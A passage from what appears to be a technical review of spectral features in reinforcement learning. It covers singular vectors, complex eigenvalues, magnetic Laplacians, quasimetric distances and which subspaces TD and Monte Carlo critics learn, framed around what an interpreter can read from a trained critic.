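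This pinning preserves some of the direction. Reversing the corridor, so that the exit is at state 1, also reverses the left vectors, so the small values lie at the other end. The symmetrised features learned within episodes, however, are the same for both corridors.

In longer corridors, the order is harder to read. With 20 states, the top left singular vector rises from state 1 to about state 7 and then falls to almost zero at state 20, so some early and late states have nearly the same value. The top two left singular vectors together place the states along a curve that never crosses itself, so an interpreter can read the order by following the curve.

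These features are the best five for an unknown reward, but they are much less useful for the corridor's own reward. Averaged over a reward in each of the 20 states in turn, the first five left vectors miss 10.5% of the total squared value, and by the theorem no other five features miss less. But if the reward is at the exit, where a designer would probably put it, the fitted value there is 0.41 instead of 1, and the fit misses 37% of the variance. The five symmetrised waves learned within episodes missed 0.5%. The left vectors are small near the exit because an agent there has little future left, so few rewards can produce high values in those states.

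### The cycle, where P has no preferred directions

If the agent returns from state 3 to state 1 and continues forever, P moves a function's values from state to state without stretching the function, so all three of P's singular values are 1. Any orthonormal basis can serve as a set of left singular vectors, so P alone gives an interpreter no reason to prefer one pattern over another. This happens in every deterministic environment in which no two states lead to the same next state.

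M does rank the patterns, because it adds up all future steps. A constant reward of 1 adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9, while a pattern that sums to zero over the cycle largely cancels as the agent goes round. The singular values of M are 10, 0.61 and 0.61. The top left singular vector is constant, and the other two span a plane with no preferred axes. On a longer ring, slow waves cancel less than fast ones, so M ranks the slow waves higher.

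For the cycle, the comparison with an undirected graph is exact:

(M M^T)^(-1) = 0.01 I + 0.9 (2I − P − P^T).

The matrix in brackets is the Laplacian of an undirected triangle. Reversing the cycle swaps P and P^T but leaves the left vectors the same, so they can't be used to tell which way the cycle runs. The way M pairs left and right vectors does depend on the direction. In the plane of the two smaller singular values, M rotates every function by 28 degrees, and for the reversed cycle it rotates them the other way. So an interpreter who knows which left vector belongs with which right vector can tell the two cycles apart.

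A more general formula relates the left vectors to the symmetrised operator of the first view. The top left singular vectors of M are the functions f for which f − γPf is smallest relative to f. If the stationary distribution weights the states, the squared size of f − γPf is

E[(f(s) − γf(s'))²] − γ² E[Var(f(s') | s)].

For γ near 1, the first term is close to the loss that networks minimise to learn the symmetrised features. The second term subtracts the part of each change that is due to chance. A feature can change at random without penalty, as long as its expected value at the next state stays close to its current value. So the singular vectors of M and the symmetrised features differ most where the agent's next state is hard to predict.

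### Predicting forwards and backwards

Self-predictive learning trains features to predict their own values at the next state, without any reward. Constant features would be perfectly predictable but useless. Tang and colleagues explain why training can avoid this outcome. They assume that the small matrix that makes the predictions is always optimal for the current features, and that the gradient does not flow into the prediction target. Then, in the limit of very small steps, the lengths of the features and the angles between them never change, so different features cannot become the same.

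They also analyse training when P is symmetric. If the initial features are orthonormal and all states are equally frequent, the sum of the squared entries of Φ^T PΦ never decreases during training. This sum is largest when the features span the eigenvectors of P with the largest |λ|, but training may not reach that maximum. In a two-state example, Tang and colleagues show it settling on a feature that is not an eigenvector. *R2R2* (2026) summarises the result as learning the top k right eigenvectors of P, but the proof covers only symmetric P. For other matrices, the sum can decrease.

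The remedy is to learn two sets of features. The left features Φ at state s predict the right features Φ̃ at the next state s', and the right features at s' predict the left features at s. The sum of the squared entries of Φ^T PΦ̃ now never decreases. Its maximum is the sum of the k largest squared singular values of P, reached when Φ spans the first k left singular vectors and Φ̃ spans the first k right singular vectors. In the three-state example with two features of each kind, the maximum is 2. A single set that spans either the two left vectors or the two right vectors reaches only 1.25.

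The proof also assumes that P^T is a transition matrix, which makes the backward predictions consistent with a Markov chain run in reverse. This requires every column of P to sum to 1, or equivalently, the agent to spend equal time in every state in the long run. Tang and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than symmetry. The ring satisfies it however strongly the agent favours one direction, but the two-room example does not, because the agent visits the door states more often than the others. A trained agent that keeps returning to a few places violates it even more. On the three-state cycle, the assumption holds, but the theorem is not very informative because all singular values of P are equal, so any left features reach the maximum if the right features match them.

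Tang and colleagues simulated the three-state example from 100 random starting points. The two-sided method improved steadily, while the one-sided method, which learns a single set of features, mostly stayed at its initial level. They designed that chain as a worst case in which left and right vectors are separated. On 100 randomly generated environments with non-symmetric P, the one-sided method improved its objective by a large margin, although not always steadily.

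The large-scale test trained a single agent on all 30 tasks of DMLab-30, which are set in a three-dimensional world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. It compared BYOL-RL, an existing method that predicts only forwards, with a version that also predicts backwards, using three random seeds for each. The two versions performed about equally well overall. Adding backward prediction raised the score by as much as 0.4 on some tasks, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and lowered it on others. This is weak evidence for the theory. We can't tell from the scores whether the networks learned singular vectors, and backward prediction may help simply because it gives the network more to learn from.

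### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations apply the same two-sided idea to M instead of P. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits them to work by Blier and colleagues and by Touati and Ollivier, both from 2021. One network produces a vector F for each state and action, and another produces a vector B for each state. Training makes their inner product approximate the expected discounted visits, divided by how common the visited state is in the data:

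F(s, a, z)^T B(s') ≈ M(s, a, s')/ρ(s').

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the data. The vector z selects one policy from a large family, so F describes the futures under each policy. B does not depend on z, so it must be the same for all the policies.

Forward-backward representations are meant to handle new rewards without further training. The agent averages r(s)B(s) over the data to get a vector z, then takes the action with the highest predicted value, F(s, a, z)^T z. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses the method to control a humanoid body. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that these representations can in theory express any reward, whereas related methods work only for rewards that a fixed set of features can express.

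*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the loss that trains the two networks. For an observed step from s to s₁ with action a, it has two parts:

1. For a random state s' from the data, the squared difference between F(s, a, z)^T B(s') and γ times the same prediction from s₁, where frozen copies of the networks make the second prediction.
2. Minus twice F(s, a, z)^T B(s₁), which raises the prediction for the state that the agent actually reached.

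The first part of the loss makes predictions at successive states agree, and the second fits them to real transitions. If the loss instead compared F^T B directly with the true visits, the theorem above would apply, and the best F and B would span the leading left and right singular vectors, weighted by ρ. With frozen targets, training may reach a different solution.

Even at that solution, the individual neurons would not be singular vectors, because multiplying F by an invertible matrix and B by its inverse transpose leaves their inner products unchanged. An interpreter can remove this ambiguity by computing F^T B for a sample of states and decomposing the resulting matrix. An ordinary critic doesn't allow this because it has no B. Its features may contain the left vectors but give no access to the right ones, and the interpreter needs both to see the direction of the cycle, which showed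 only in their pairing.

The length of F and B, d, limits how much of M they can represent. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the quality of the result depends on d and on how well the data cover the environment. Dubail and colleagues argue that M itself is not close to any matrix of low rank. A short calculation shows why. With stationary weights, I − γP stretches no function by more than 1 + γ, so every singular value of M is at least 1/(1 + γ), or 0.53 at γ = 0.9. If there are a million states and d is a few hundred, F and B leave out nearly a million singular values of at least this size.

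Dubail and colleagues ignore the first k steps and decompose P^k M. In the example with shared futures and pasts, the rows of M for states 1 and 2 differ only in the visit at time zero. Dropping that visit makes the rows identical and reduces the rank from 3 to 2. In a discrete version of the PointMaze maze, they found that goal-reaching policies built from low-rank approximations performed best with a nonzero k. Their theory relates the k needed to how quickly the agent's position stops depending on where it started within a region. On the cycle, the position always depends on the starting point, and the singular values remain 10, 0.61 and 0.61 for every k.

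Some forward-backward methods already include a one-step shift. The second part of the loss above starts counting at s₁, and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration* explicitly defines M this way. So part of the objection does not apply to these methods, although one step may be too few.

Dubail and colleagues also qualify the claim that singular vectors are easy to estimate. Their bound on the error of a rank-r estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions, but it grows as the r-th and (r+1)-th singular values get closer. It also grows if a few states dominate the leading singular vectors, because it bounds the error at the worst state, not the average error. An interpreter should therefore choose r at a clear gap between singular values and expect less accuracy for rare states.

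More recent work concerns the policies more than the representation. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which the optimal policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and exact F and B exist but may not recover it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a search over z, because the z computed from the reward may not select the best available policy. Neither problem prevents an interpreter from reading M out of the two networks.

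### When the spectrum changes

The usual objection to singular vectors is that TD learning can diverge on them. Ghosh and Bellemare trace this to the difference between a matrix and its best low-rank approximation. If the features are the first k left singular vectors of P, weighted by the frequencies in the data, then projecting P onto them gives its best rank-k approximation, P̂. TD learning is then stable if every eigenvalue of P̂ has a real part below 1/γ, the condition from the previous section. But minimising the approximation error does not control the eigenvalues of P̂, which can lie far from those of P.

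This happens in the ledge example. Suppose 80% of the data come from the ledge and 20% from the ground, γ is 0.9, and there are no rewards, so the true values are zero. The top left singular vector of P is 1 on the ledge and 1.77 on the ground. Suppose the critic uses this vector as its only feature, with a weight of 1. On the ledge it predicts 1, and its target is 0.9 times the average of 1 and 1.77, or 1.24, so the update raises the weight. On the ground it predicts 1.77 and its target is 1.59, so the update lowers the weight. The data contain four times as many steps from the ledge, so the weight keeps growing. The eigenvalues of P are 1 and 0.5, but the nonzero eigenvalue of its rank-one approximation is 1.22, above the limit of 1/γ = 1.11.

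Ghosh and Bellemare state the condition for P more strictly, requiring every eigenvalue of P̂ to have magnitude below 1/γ. This is sufficient but not necessary, although they call it both, because the result they derive it from restricts only the real parts of the eigenvalues. For singular vectors of M, TD learning is stable exactly when every nonzero eigenvalue of the rank-k approximation of M has a positive real part. A single feature always meets this condition, because M has no negative entries and so its top left and right singular vectors overlap. Several features can fail to meet it, as they did for most small numbers of features in the four-room experiments.

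Supporters of the third view can reply that this is a problem for learning but not for interpretation, because an interpreter computes the singular vectors after training and updates no weights. The divergence also disappears when the data come from the policy being evaluated. Monte Carlo training, which a later section connects to the left singular vectors of M, has no moving target.

The reply works if singular vectors are meant to describe the environment, but less well if they are meant to predict what a critic contains. This is because many agents learn by TD from stored data that older policies collected, and a critic that diverges on a set of features is unlikely to still have those features when training ends.

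## Fourth view: treat direction as information

Reversing a cycle changes neither the left singular vectors of M nor the symmetrised features. Neither can show an interpreter which way an agent patrols a loop, or whether it can climb back after a drop. The fourth view holds that complex eigenvalues and unequal distances describe the environment and the agent's route through it, so a method that removes them to get tidier features discards the information the interpreter wanted.

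### Period and persistence

A real eigenvalue between 0 and 1 describes a pattern over the states that fades in place. A complex eigenvalue describes a pattern that fades while it travels round a loop. If λ has modulus r and phase θ (in radians), each step multiplies the height of the pattern by r and advances it by θ, so

period = 2π/θ steps, persistence = −1/ln r steps.

The persistence is the time the pattern takes to fall to 1/e, or 37%, of its initial height.

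On the 12-state ring with p = 0.9, the slowest pair has λ = 0.866 + 0.4i and its conjugate. The modulus is 0.954 and the phase is 0.433 (24.8 degrees), so the period is 14.5 steps and the persistence is 21 steps. The agent advances 0.8 states per step on average, so a lap takes about 15 steps, and the period is a good estimate of the lap time. After one period the pattern still has half its height, so the agent's current position is a useful guide to where it will be a lap later.

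The ring has four more complex pairs:

| Times the wave winds round the ring | Eigenvalues | Period (steps) | Persistence (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 ± 0.4i | 14.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.5 ± 0.693i | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | ±0.8i | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 ± 0.693i | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 5 | −0.866 ± 0.4i | 2.3 | 21 |

All five pairs come from the same loop, so counting complex pairs overstates the number of cycles. In *Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators*, Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito (2026) prove that if we rank all the eigenvalues of a single-loop chain by real part, including the real ones, a complex pair in second and third place winds round the loop once, a pair in fourth and fifth place winds round twice, and so on. They also give a counterexample showing that this rule can fail when there are several loops.

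The period is a poor estimate of the lap time if the pattern fades long before a period is over. In the nine-state chain that Frank and colleagues analysed, the eigenvalue pair that separates the three blocks is 0.948 ± 0.028i, which gives a persistence of 19 steps and a period of about 210. Yet the agent spends an average of 28 steps in each block, so a lap takes 84 steps on average. Because the agent leaves each block at a random time, its starting position stops mattering long before the lap is over, and the phase reflects only the beginning of the drift.

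Seabrook and Wiskott point out that an eigenvalue λ of P, even a complex one, becomes 1/(1 − γλ) in M. An interpreter who has M instead of P must therefore convert the eigenvalues before reading rotation from their phases. At γ = 0.9 the ring's slowest pair becomes 1.24 ± 2.02i, whose phase is 58 degrees. Reading that phase as the rotation per step would give a period of about 6 steps instead of 14.5.

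### A plane in which the state rotates

A critic's features are real-valued, so a complex pair appears in them as two real functions, x and y. On the ring, x(s) = cos(30° × s) and y(s) = sin(30° × s). If we plot each state at the point (x(s), y(s)), the 12 states lie on a circle like the hours on a clock. At each step the agent's point moves 30 degrees forwards with probability 0.9 or 30 degrees back with probability 0.1. The average of those two positions, weighted by probability, is 24.8 degrees ahead of the current point and 5% closer to the centre. Multiplying by λ has the same effect. The rotation comes from the direction of travel, and the shrinkage comes from uncertainty about the next step.

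The two axes of this plane are arbitrary. Multiplying the eigenvector x + iy by a complex number of modulus 1 gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, which only rotates the plot, so P doesn't determine which state appears at the top. If a neuron in a critic peaks at one state of a loop, that alone is no evidence that the state is special, since another training run could put the peak elsewhere.

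An interpreter cannot tell the direction from the eigenvalues alone. P and its time reversal P* have the same eigenvalues, so the ring and its reversal have the same periods and persistences. The direction is the order in which the rotation passes through the states, so an interpreter must be able to recognise a few states along the loop to identify it.

If we scale x and y so that x² + y² averages 1 under the stationary distribution, the imaginary part of λ also has a geometric meaning:

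Im λ = E[x(s)y(s') − y(s)x(s')].

This is twice the average signed area of the triangle with corners at the centre, the agent's current image and its next one. Im λ is also, up to scale, the difference between averages that showed a net flow in the first view. On the ring it is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4.

In *Matrix-Space Reinforcement Learning for Reusing Local Transition Geometry*, Zhang, Joe-Wong and Lan (2026) give an agent a summary of its past transitions that retains this kind of circulation. The summary combines the midpoint of each step with its directed displacement. In transfer to new tasks, their method averaged 0.73 on a measure of learning speed, against 0.65 for the same method without pretraining. This is weak evidence that direction helps, because the summary also records rewards and actions. They do not claim that the summary preserves the full layout of the environment.

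The real part of λ measures how smooth its eigenvector is. Sevi, Rilling and Borgnat (2018), in *Harmonic analysis on directed graphs and applications*, prove that 1 − Re λ equals half the average squared change of a complex eigenvector over one step, divided by its average squared size. This extends the reversible result to complex eigenvectors and gives a reason to rank them by real part. But the quantity is the same for P, P* and every mixture of the two, so it contains no information about direction. On the ring, it is 0.134 for the slowest pair at every p.

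A single set of waves can also serve several actions. In *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells*, Yu, Behrens and Burgess (2020) consider environments in which an action such as "move north" has the same effect everywhere. All such actions share the same eigenvectors, and changing the direction of movement changes only the phases of the eigenvalues. An agent can therefore predict the result of any action by reweighting one fixed set of features. In a 10 by 10 grid with a constant wind, this method led straight to the goal, and it still found the shortest path after they added a wall and corrected M for it.

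In a test they call preliminary, Yu and colleagues also fed such waves to a network learning CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. It learned much faster than the same network did without them. Because Yu and colleagues supplied the waves, the test does not show that a critic develops them by itself.

### What a complex pair proves

A complex eigenvalue is proof that the agent favours one direction round some loop. The logarithm of the ratio in Kolmogorov's criterion is the loop's affinity, which is 12 ln 9, or 26.4, for the ring. Kolchinsky and colleagues state their results for continuous time and give a standard conversion to discrete steps. Their theorem implies that for every non-real eigenvalue λ there is a loop of n ≥ 3 states, with affinity F > 0, such that

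|Im λ| / (1 − Re λ) ≤ tanh(F/2n) × cot(π/n).

On the ring both sides equal 2.99, because the bound is exact when every state of a single loop has the same transition probabilities.

An interpreter can use the inequality to infer a minimum length and a minimum bias for some loop in the environment from one eigenvalue, without its eigenvector. The hyperbolic tangent is at most 1, so a ratio of 2.99 requires cot(π/n) to be at least 2.99, and the loop must therefore have at least 10 states. The right-hand side is also at most F/2π, so the agent must be at least 100 million times more likely to go round that loop in one direction than in the other. The true figure is 9^12, or about 280 billion.

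The converse fails, as the two-room chain with a preference of 0.6 and only real eigenvalues showed.

### Frequencies on directed graphs

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers who analyse signals on networks have tried to build a Fourier analysis from these complex eigenvectors. The eigenvectors may not be orthogonal, so the researchers pair each one with a left eigenvector, a row vector that P also only rescales, to measure how much of the original eigenvector a signal contains. *Harmonic Analysis on Directed Networks via a Biorthogonal Laplacian Calculus* (2026) develops this approach for a directed Laplacian and warns that small errors in these measurements can cause large errors in the reconstructed signal.

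*Asymmetry in Spectral Graph Theory* (Gokavarapu, 2025) does the same for P and tests when the method becomes unreliable. On a one-way ring, the eigenvectors' condition number κ was 1. Adding one heavily weighted shortcut across the ring raised κ to 28 and increased the error in reconstructing a slow signal from samples 3.6-fold, though the error was tiny both times. Real buildings have shortcuts, so an interpreter should check κ before trusting a complex eigenvalue's pattern.

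A companion paper, also called *Asymmetry in Spectral Graph Theory* (2025), links the imaginary part of an eigenvalue to circulation and leaves a proper directed notion of frequency to future work.

### The magnetic Laplacian

Another approach is to use the magnetic Laplacian, an operator that keeps direction and still has orthogonal eigenvectors. It is named after a similar matrix in physics, which describes a charged particle moving on a network in a magnetic field. The construction starts from the undirected graph, in which each link has the average weight of its two directions. It then multiplies the entry for a one-way link by a complex number of modulus 1, with phase −2πg when the row is the state the link leaves and +2πg when the row is the state it enters. Two-way links get no phase. If H is the resulting matrix and K is the diagonal matrix of each state's total link weight, the Laplacian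 is K − H.

The charge g sets how strongly direction counts. H is Hermitian (equal to its own conjugate transpose), so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors are orthogonal, although complex. Setting g = 0 essentially gives back the undirected Laplacian, as *What Are Good Positional Encodings for Directed Graphs?* (2024) notes.

On a one-way ring, the eigenvectors are again waves. After normalization by the link weights, a wave that advances by θ per state has eigenvalue 1 − cos(θ − 2πg). With 12 states and g = 1/12, the lowest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector advances by 30 degrees with each step the agent takes. On the reversed ring, the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue advances the other way, so a single eigenvector is enough to tell the direction of travel.

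The magnetic Laplacian works even better on the corridor, where P itself has only one eigenvector. *Magnetic Eigenmaps for the Visualization of Directed Networks* (Fanuel, Alaíz and colleagues, 2016) shows that on a graph without loops, the magnetic Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as the undirected Laplacian for every g, and each of its eigenvectors is an undirected one multiplied by a phase that records position. With g = 1/40, the phase of the lowest eigenvector of the 20-state corridor advances by 9 degrees per state, from 0 to 171 degrees, so an interpreter can read off the order of the states and the direction of travel.

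The same argument holds for any graph in which all routes between two states have the same length, such as a grid where the agent moves only right or down. Fanuel and colleagues are therefore too strict in saying that only graphs without loops behave this way. When route lengths differ, the links conflict and the eigenvectors can only fit them approximately, as *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs* (2023) explains.

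The compromise carries information about the direction of the links. Suppose three states form a triangle of one-way links, and g = 1/3, so each link adds 120 degrees. If the agent can go round the triangle, the phases add up to a full turn and the lowest eigenvalue is 0. If we reverse one link, two routes of different lengths lead from one state to another, so the phases no longer match and the lowest eigenvalue rises to 0.23. The undirected Laplacian is the same in both cases. *Ollivier's Ricci Curvature on Complex-weighted Graphs* (2026) compares the same two triangles by stacking three copies of the graph, with each one-way link leading up one layer. After the reversal, the stack becomes a single loop of nine states, because the phases match only after three laps.

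#### Choosing the charge

The result depends heavily on g. With g = 1/4 on the 12-state ring, the lowest eigenvector advances by 90 degrees per step, so states four apart get the same phase and the ring appears to have four states. Fanuel and colleagues suggest 1/3 for graphs with directed triangles and 1/4 for graphs with directed four-state loops, but say there is no established method for choosing g. *MGC* (2021) calls the choice "a tough issue" and searches the graph for directed loops, setting g to 1/m for a loop of m states. For graphs without directed loops it sets g to 0, which would discard the direction of the corridor.

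An interpreter who does not know the loops in advance could compute the lowest eigenvalue for many values of g. On the 12-state ring, this eigenvalue returns to 0 at every multiple of g = 1/12, so the spacing of the zeros gives the loop's length. In a graph with several loops of different lengths, the minima would be harder to interpret.

The standard definition also ignores how often the agent uses each link. On the ring with p = 0.9, the agent sometimes steps backwards, so every link counts as two-way and the phases vanish. To detect this forward bias, the interpreter would have to make the phases depend on transition probabilities and justify that choice too. *Path Laplacian Encodings for Directed Graphs* (2026) points out that directed graphs have no unique counterpart of the Laplacian, and that different constructions preserve different aspects of direction.

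### Learning a one-way distance

The most direct way to describe a layout is to record the number of steps from each state to every other state. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal g, the value of the best policy from s is −d(s, g), where d(s, g) is the least expected number of steps from s to g. Going through a third state w cannot beat the best route, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). But d(s, g) and d(g, s) may differ, so d is a quasimetric, a distance that satisfies this inequality but need not be symmetric. Unlike the commute time in the first view, it can give different lengths for the trip out and the trip back on the one-way ring. The distance from the ground to the top of a ledge that the agent cannot climb is infinite.

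Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, train a network whose output is always a quasimetric. According to *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which summarises the method, training has two parts:

1. For each observed step, the distance from s to s' must not exceed the cost of that step.
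2. Subject to this limit, training pushes the distances between random pairs of states as high as possible.

Suppose we have seen the agent move from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3. The first rule caps both distances at 1, so the triangle inequality caps the distance from 1 to 3 at 2. Pushing the distances up raises this one to exactly 2, the length of the shortest route. No observed step leads from 2 back to 1, so nothing caps the distance from 2 to 1, and it grows until training stops or the loss flattens.

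Wang and colleagues analysed the method on a discretised MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They also report better sample efficiency on standard goal-reaching benchmarks, with either state variables or images as input. They prove that the method recovers the optimal values, but *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this guarantee assumes networks able to represent any quasimetric.

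The first rule also wrongly treats every observed step as one the agent can choose. If the agent slips off a ledge once in 100 steps, the learned distance to the ground is 1, although an agent trying to get down would wait about 100 steps.

The successor distance, from *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024), allows for chance. For a fixed policy it is

d(s, g) = ln M(g, g) − ln M(s, g).

M(s, g) equals M(g, g) times the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps the agent takes to first reach g. Dividing d by −ln γ therefore converts it into steps. On the ring with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, a neighbour is 1.2 steps away in the agent's preferred direction and 10.8 in the other. In the earlier ledge-and-ground example, the trip down takes 1.9 steps and the trip up takes infinitely many, although the two states were close together in the left singular vectors' coordinates.

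An interpreter needs to know which policy the distance describes. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell states that followed a given state from states that did not, recovers the distance under the policy that collected the data (the behavioural distance), not the shortest possible distance (the optimal distance). An agent that never uses a ramp has an infinite behavioural distance to its top, even if it could climb the ramp at any time. Someone worried about irreversible actions needs the optimal distance to assess what the agent could undo and the behavioural distance to assess what it does.

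### Noise, resets and untrained distances

Sampling noise can give an estimated transition matrix complex eigenvalues when the true chain has none. In *Estimation and uncertainty of reversible Markov models* (2015), Trendelkamp-Schroer, Wu and colleagues simulated 20 steps of a reversible three-state chain with eigenvalues 1, 0.42 and 0.18. The transition matrix estimated from the counts has eigenvalues 1 and 0.29 ± 0.15i. Taken literally, the complex pair describes a cycle that has a period of 13 steps but fades in less than one step. In their data from a simulated molecule, the estimate also had complex eigenvalues, but its slowest processes were almost the same as in a reversible fit.

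Their remedy is to force the estimate to be reversible, which also roughly halves the number of free parameters. This is reasonable for a molecule at equilibrium, where physics guarantees reversibility, but an interpreter who did the same would be assuming the answer to the question. The interpreter would do better to use the reversible fit as a null hypothesis, simulating many records of the same length from it and checking how often a complex pair as strong as the observed one appears.

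Slow pairs also need this test when the layout is symmetric. On an unbiased ring of 12 states, the two slowest waves share the eigenvalue 0.866. If p is estimated as 0.51 instead of 0.5, they become a complex pair with a period of about 540 steps and a persistence of 7. A long period with a short persistence is therefore a warning that the cycle may come from estimation error, but the nine-state chain has such a pair and its cycle is genuine.

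A real cycle may also come from the training setup rather than the environment. Seabrook and Wiskott show that a chain that can return to a state only at multiples of d steps has d evenly spaced eigenvalues of modulus 1. The 20-state corridor is such a chain when resets count as steps. Its slowest complex pair has a period of 20 steps and never fades, even though the corridor itself has no passage from the goal back to the start.

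No published study seems to have read complex pairs or magnetic eigenvectors out of a trained agent. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, which builds features for agents that learn a series of tasks, still symmetrises the transition matrix. Its predictions of future features are exact for a walk that is equally likely to run forwards or backwards in time, but only approximate for the policy itself. To try complex pairs on a critic, an interpreter would first have to fit a small transition matrix to the critic's activations, as a later section describes.

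Computing distances usually requires training a network to produce them. Forward-backward representations are a partial exception. They approximate M(s, g) divided by the frequency of g in the data, and that frequency cancels in the successor distance, so an interpreter can compute the distance from the forward and backward networks. The estimate is least reliable for states the agent rarely reaches, where M is close to zero and small errors in M change its logarithm a lot.

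An ordinary critic contains much less. If the only reward is at the goal, the critic's values are proportional to one column of M, so they give the distance from every state to the goal. In the 20-state corridor, the value at the start is 0.135, and ln(0.135)/ln(0.9) is 19, the correct number of steps. The values don't give the distances between other pairs of states, including those from the goal back to other states.

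## Which subspace a trained critic reaches

A critic that outputs only values has no distance function or backward network to read, so an interpreter has to know how value training shapes its hidden layer. Le Lan and colleagues worked this out for a simplified critic. Monte Carlo training leads to left singular vectors of M, recommended under the third view, while TD learning leads to invariant subspaces of P, recommended under the second. The two coincide if P is symmetric and all states are equally frequent, so the choice of training rule matters mainly when transitions are directed.

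### Three training rules

The simplified critic predicts the values of several rewards at once under a fixed policy. Each reward, or prediction task, is a column of a matrix G, so the true values are MG. The predictions are ΦW, where W has one column of weights per task. In the central case, G is the identity matrix, so each state has its own task, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the true values are the columns of M. The features are tabular, meaning that training can change one state's features without changing any other's. The loss weights all states equally.

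Monte Carlo training minimises the squared difference between ΦW and MG. With k features, ΦW has rank at most k, so by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem the best features span the same subspace as the first k left singular vectors of MG. Stochastic gradient descent can find this subspace.

TD learning replaces the true values with the target G + γPΦW and treats this target as a constant when it computes the gradient. The target moves as the features change, so TD does not in general minimise any fixed loss. Le Lan and colleagues therefore ask where the updates stop. Suppose G is the identity and the weights have settled for the current features, which gives

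W = (Φ^T (I − γP) Φ)^(-1) Φ^T.

The features stop changing when ((I − γP)ΦW − I)W^T = 0. Multiplying by M gives MW^T = Φ(WW^T). By the formula for W, the columns of W^T span the same space as the features. That space is therefore an invariant subspace of M, and so also of P.

Residual-gradient training, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1995, also lets the gradient flow into the target. It minimises the squared size of (I − γP)ΦW − G, and Le Lan and colleagues show that the best features span M times the first k left singular vectors of G. If G is the identity, all its singular values are equal, so this condition doesn't determine a particular subspace. The minimum loss is the number of states minus k for every set of k independent features, so the gradient is zero and the features stay at their initial values.

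| Training rule | Features for general tasks G | Features with one task per state |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | first left singular vectors of MG | first left singular vectors of M |
| TD | invariant subspace of MGG^T | invariant subspace of P |
| Residual gradient | M times the first left singular vectors of G | any subspace |

The result for TD depends on weighting all states equally. If the critic is trained on states with frequencies D and still has one task per state, its features can stop only at invariant subspaces of MD, which generally differ from those of P even for a reversible chain. The difference is small in the two-room example with one door, where the feature that separates the rooms has values of ±0.65 at the door instead of ±0.59, relative to the inner states. It could be much larger if a trained agent rarely visits large parts of its environment.

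Monte Carlo and TD can target the same subspace even when transitions are directed. On the ring, P is normal however strongly the agent favours one direction, so the left singular vectors of M span the same planes as the eigenvectors of P. The singular values of M also rank these planes in the same order as the real parts of the eigenvalues of P. With an odd number of features, the two rules therefore target the same waves. They differ when P is not normal, as in the corridor, or when the number of features splits a complex pair.

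### Why the other subspaces are unstable

A critic's features could stop changing at any invariant subspace, including a useless one. Le Lan and colleagues show that most of these stopping points are unstable, assuming that the transition matrix P has a full set of real eigenvectors, the weights adapt instantly to the features, and the learning steps are very small.

The case of one feature shows the mechanism. Suppose the feature is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, scaled to unit length, and add a small amount of another eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. From their proof, the part of this addition perpendicular to the feature grows at a rate proportional to

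γ(μ − λ)/(1 − γλ)².

It grows if μ is larger than λ and shrinks if μ is smaller. On an unbiased ring, for example, a feature equal to the slowest wave is unstable because any trace of the constant function grows, while traces of faster waves die out. With k features, by the theorem, a subspace is unstable if it leaves out one of the top k eigenvectors, provided there is a gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next.

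This result does not prove that TD reaches the top subspace. Le Lan and colleagues write in their introduction that the features converge to it, but after the theorem they more cautiously call the result a step towards establishing that the features either converge there or diverge. The same growth formula implies that any small departure from the top subspace shrinks, so features that start nearby should return to it. It is still an open question what happens to features that start far away.

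Tang and colleagues found similar resting points in self-predictive learning. If P has a full set of real eigenvectors, the features can rest at the span of any k of them. They note that complex eigenvectors make the resting points more complicated. Their two-sided method is designed to find singular vectors instead.

### Two features on a three-state cycle

When the transition matrix has complex eigenvalues, TD may have no subspace to converge to. For example, a critic with two features has no top subspace on the three-state cycle, as explained under the second view.

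Suppose one feature is the constant function and the other is a unit-length pattern u in the plane of patterns that sum to zero. The TD target for u contains γPu, and P turns u by 120 degrees within the plane. The weights can fit the part of Pu along u but not the perpendicular part, which pulls the feature sideways. This pull is equally strong whichever way u points in the plane, so the feature turns forever at a constant rate proportional to γ sin 120°/(1 + γ/2)². Le Lan and colleagues recorded the subspaces on this chain during the last training steps, and all of them differed.

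Bootstrapping passes values from each state back to the one before it. Since (Pu)(s) = u(s + 1), the feature moves towards a copy of itself shifted one state earlier in the cycle, so its peak travels against the agent's direction of movement. An interpreter with frequent snapshots of such a critic could use the direction of this rotation to tell which way the agent goes round, which no single snapshot would show.

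Some features can stay fixed while others rotate. On the 12-state ring with p = 0.9, three of a critic's four features can stay fixed on the constant function and the slowest pair of waves while the fourth rotates within the plane of the next pair. If P is normal and states have equal weight, a feature rotating alone in the plane of an eigenvalue pair a ± bi turns at a rate proportional to γb/(1 − γa)².

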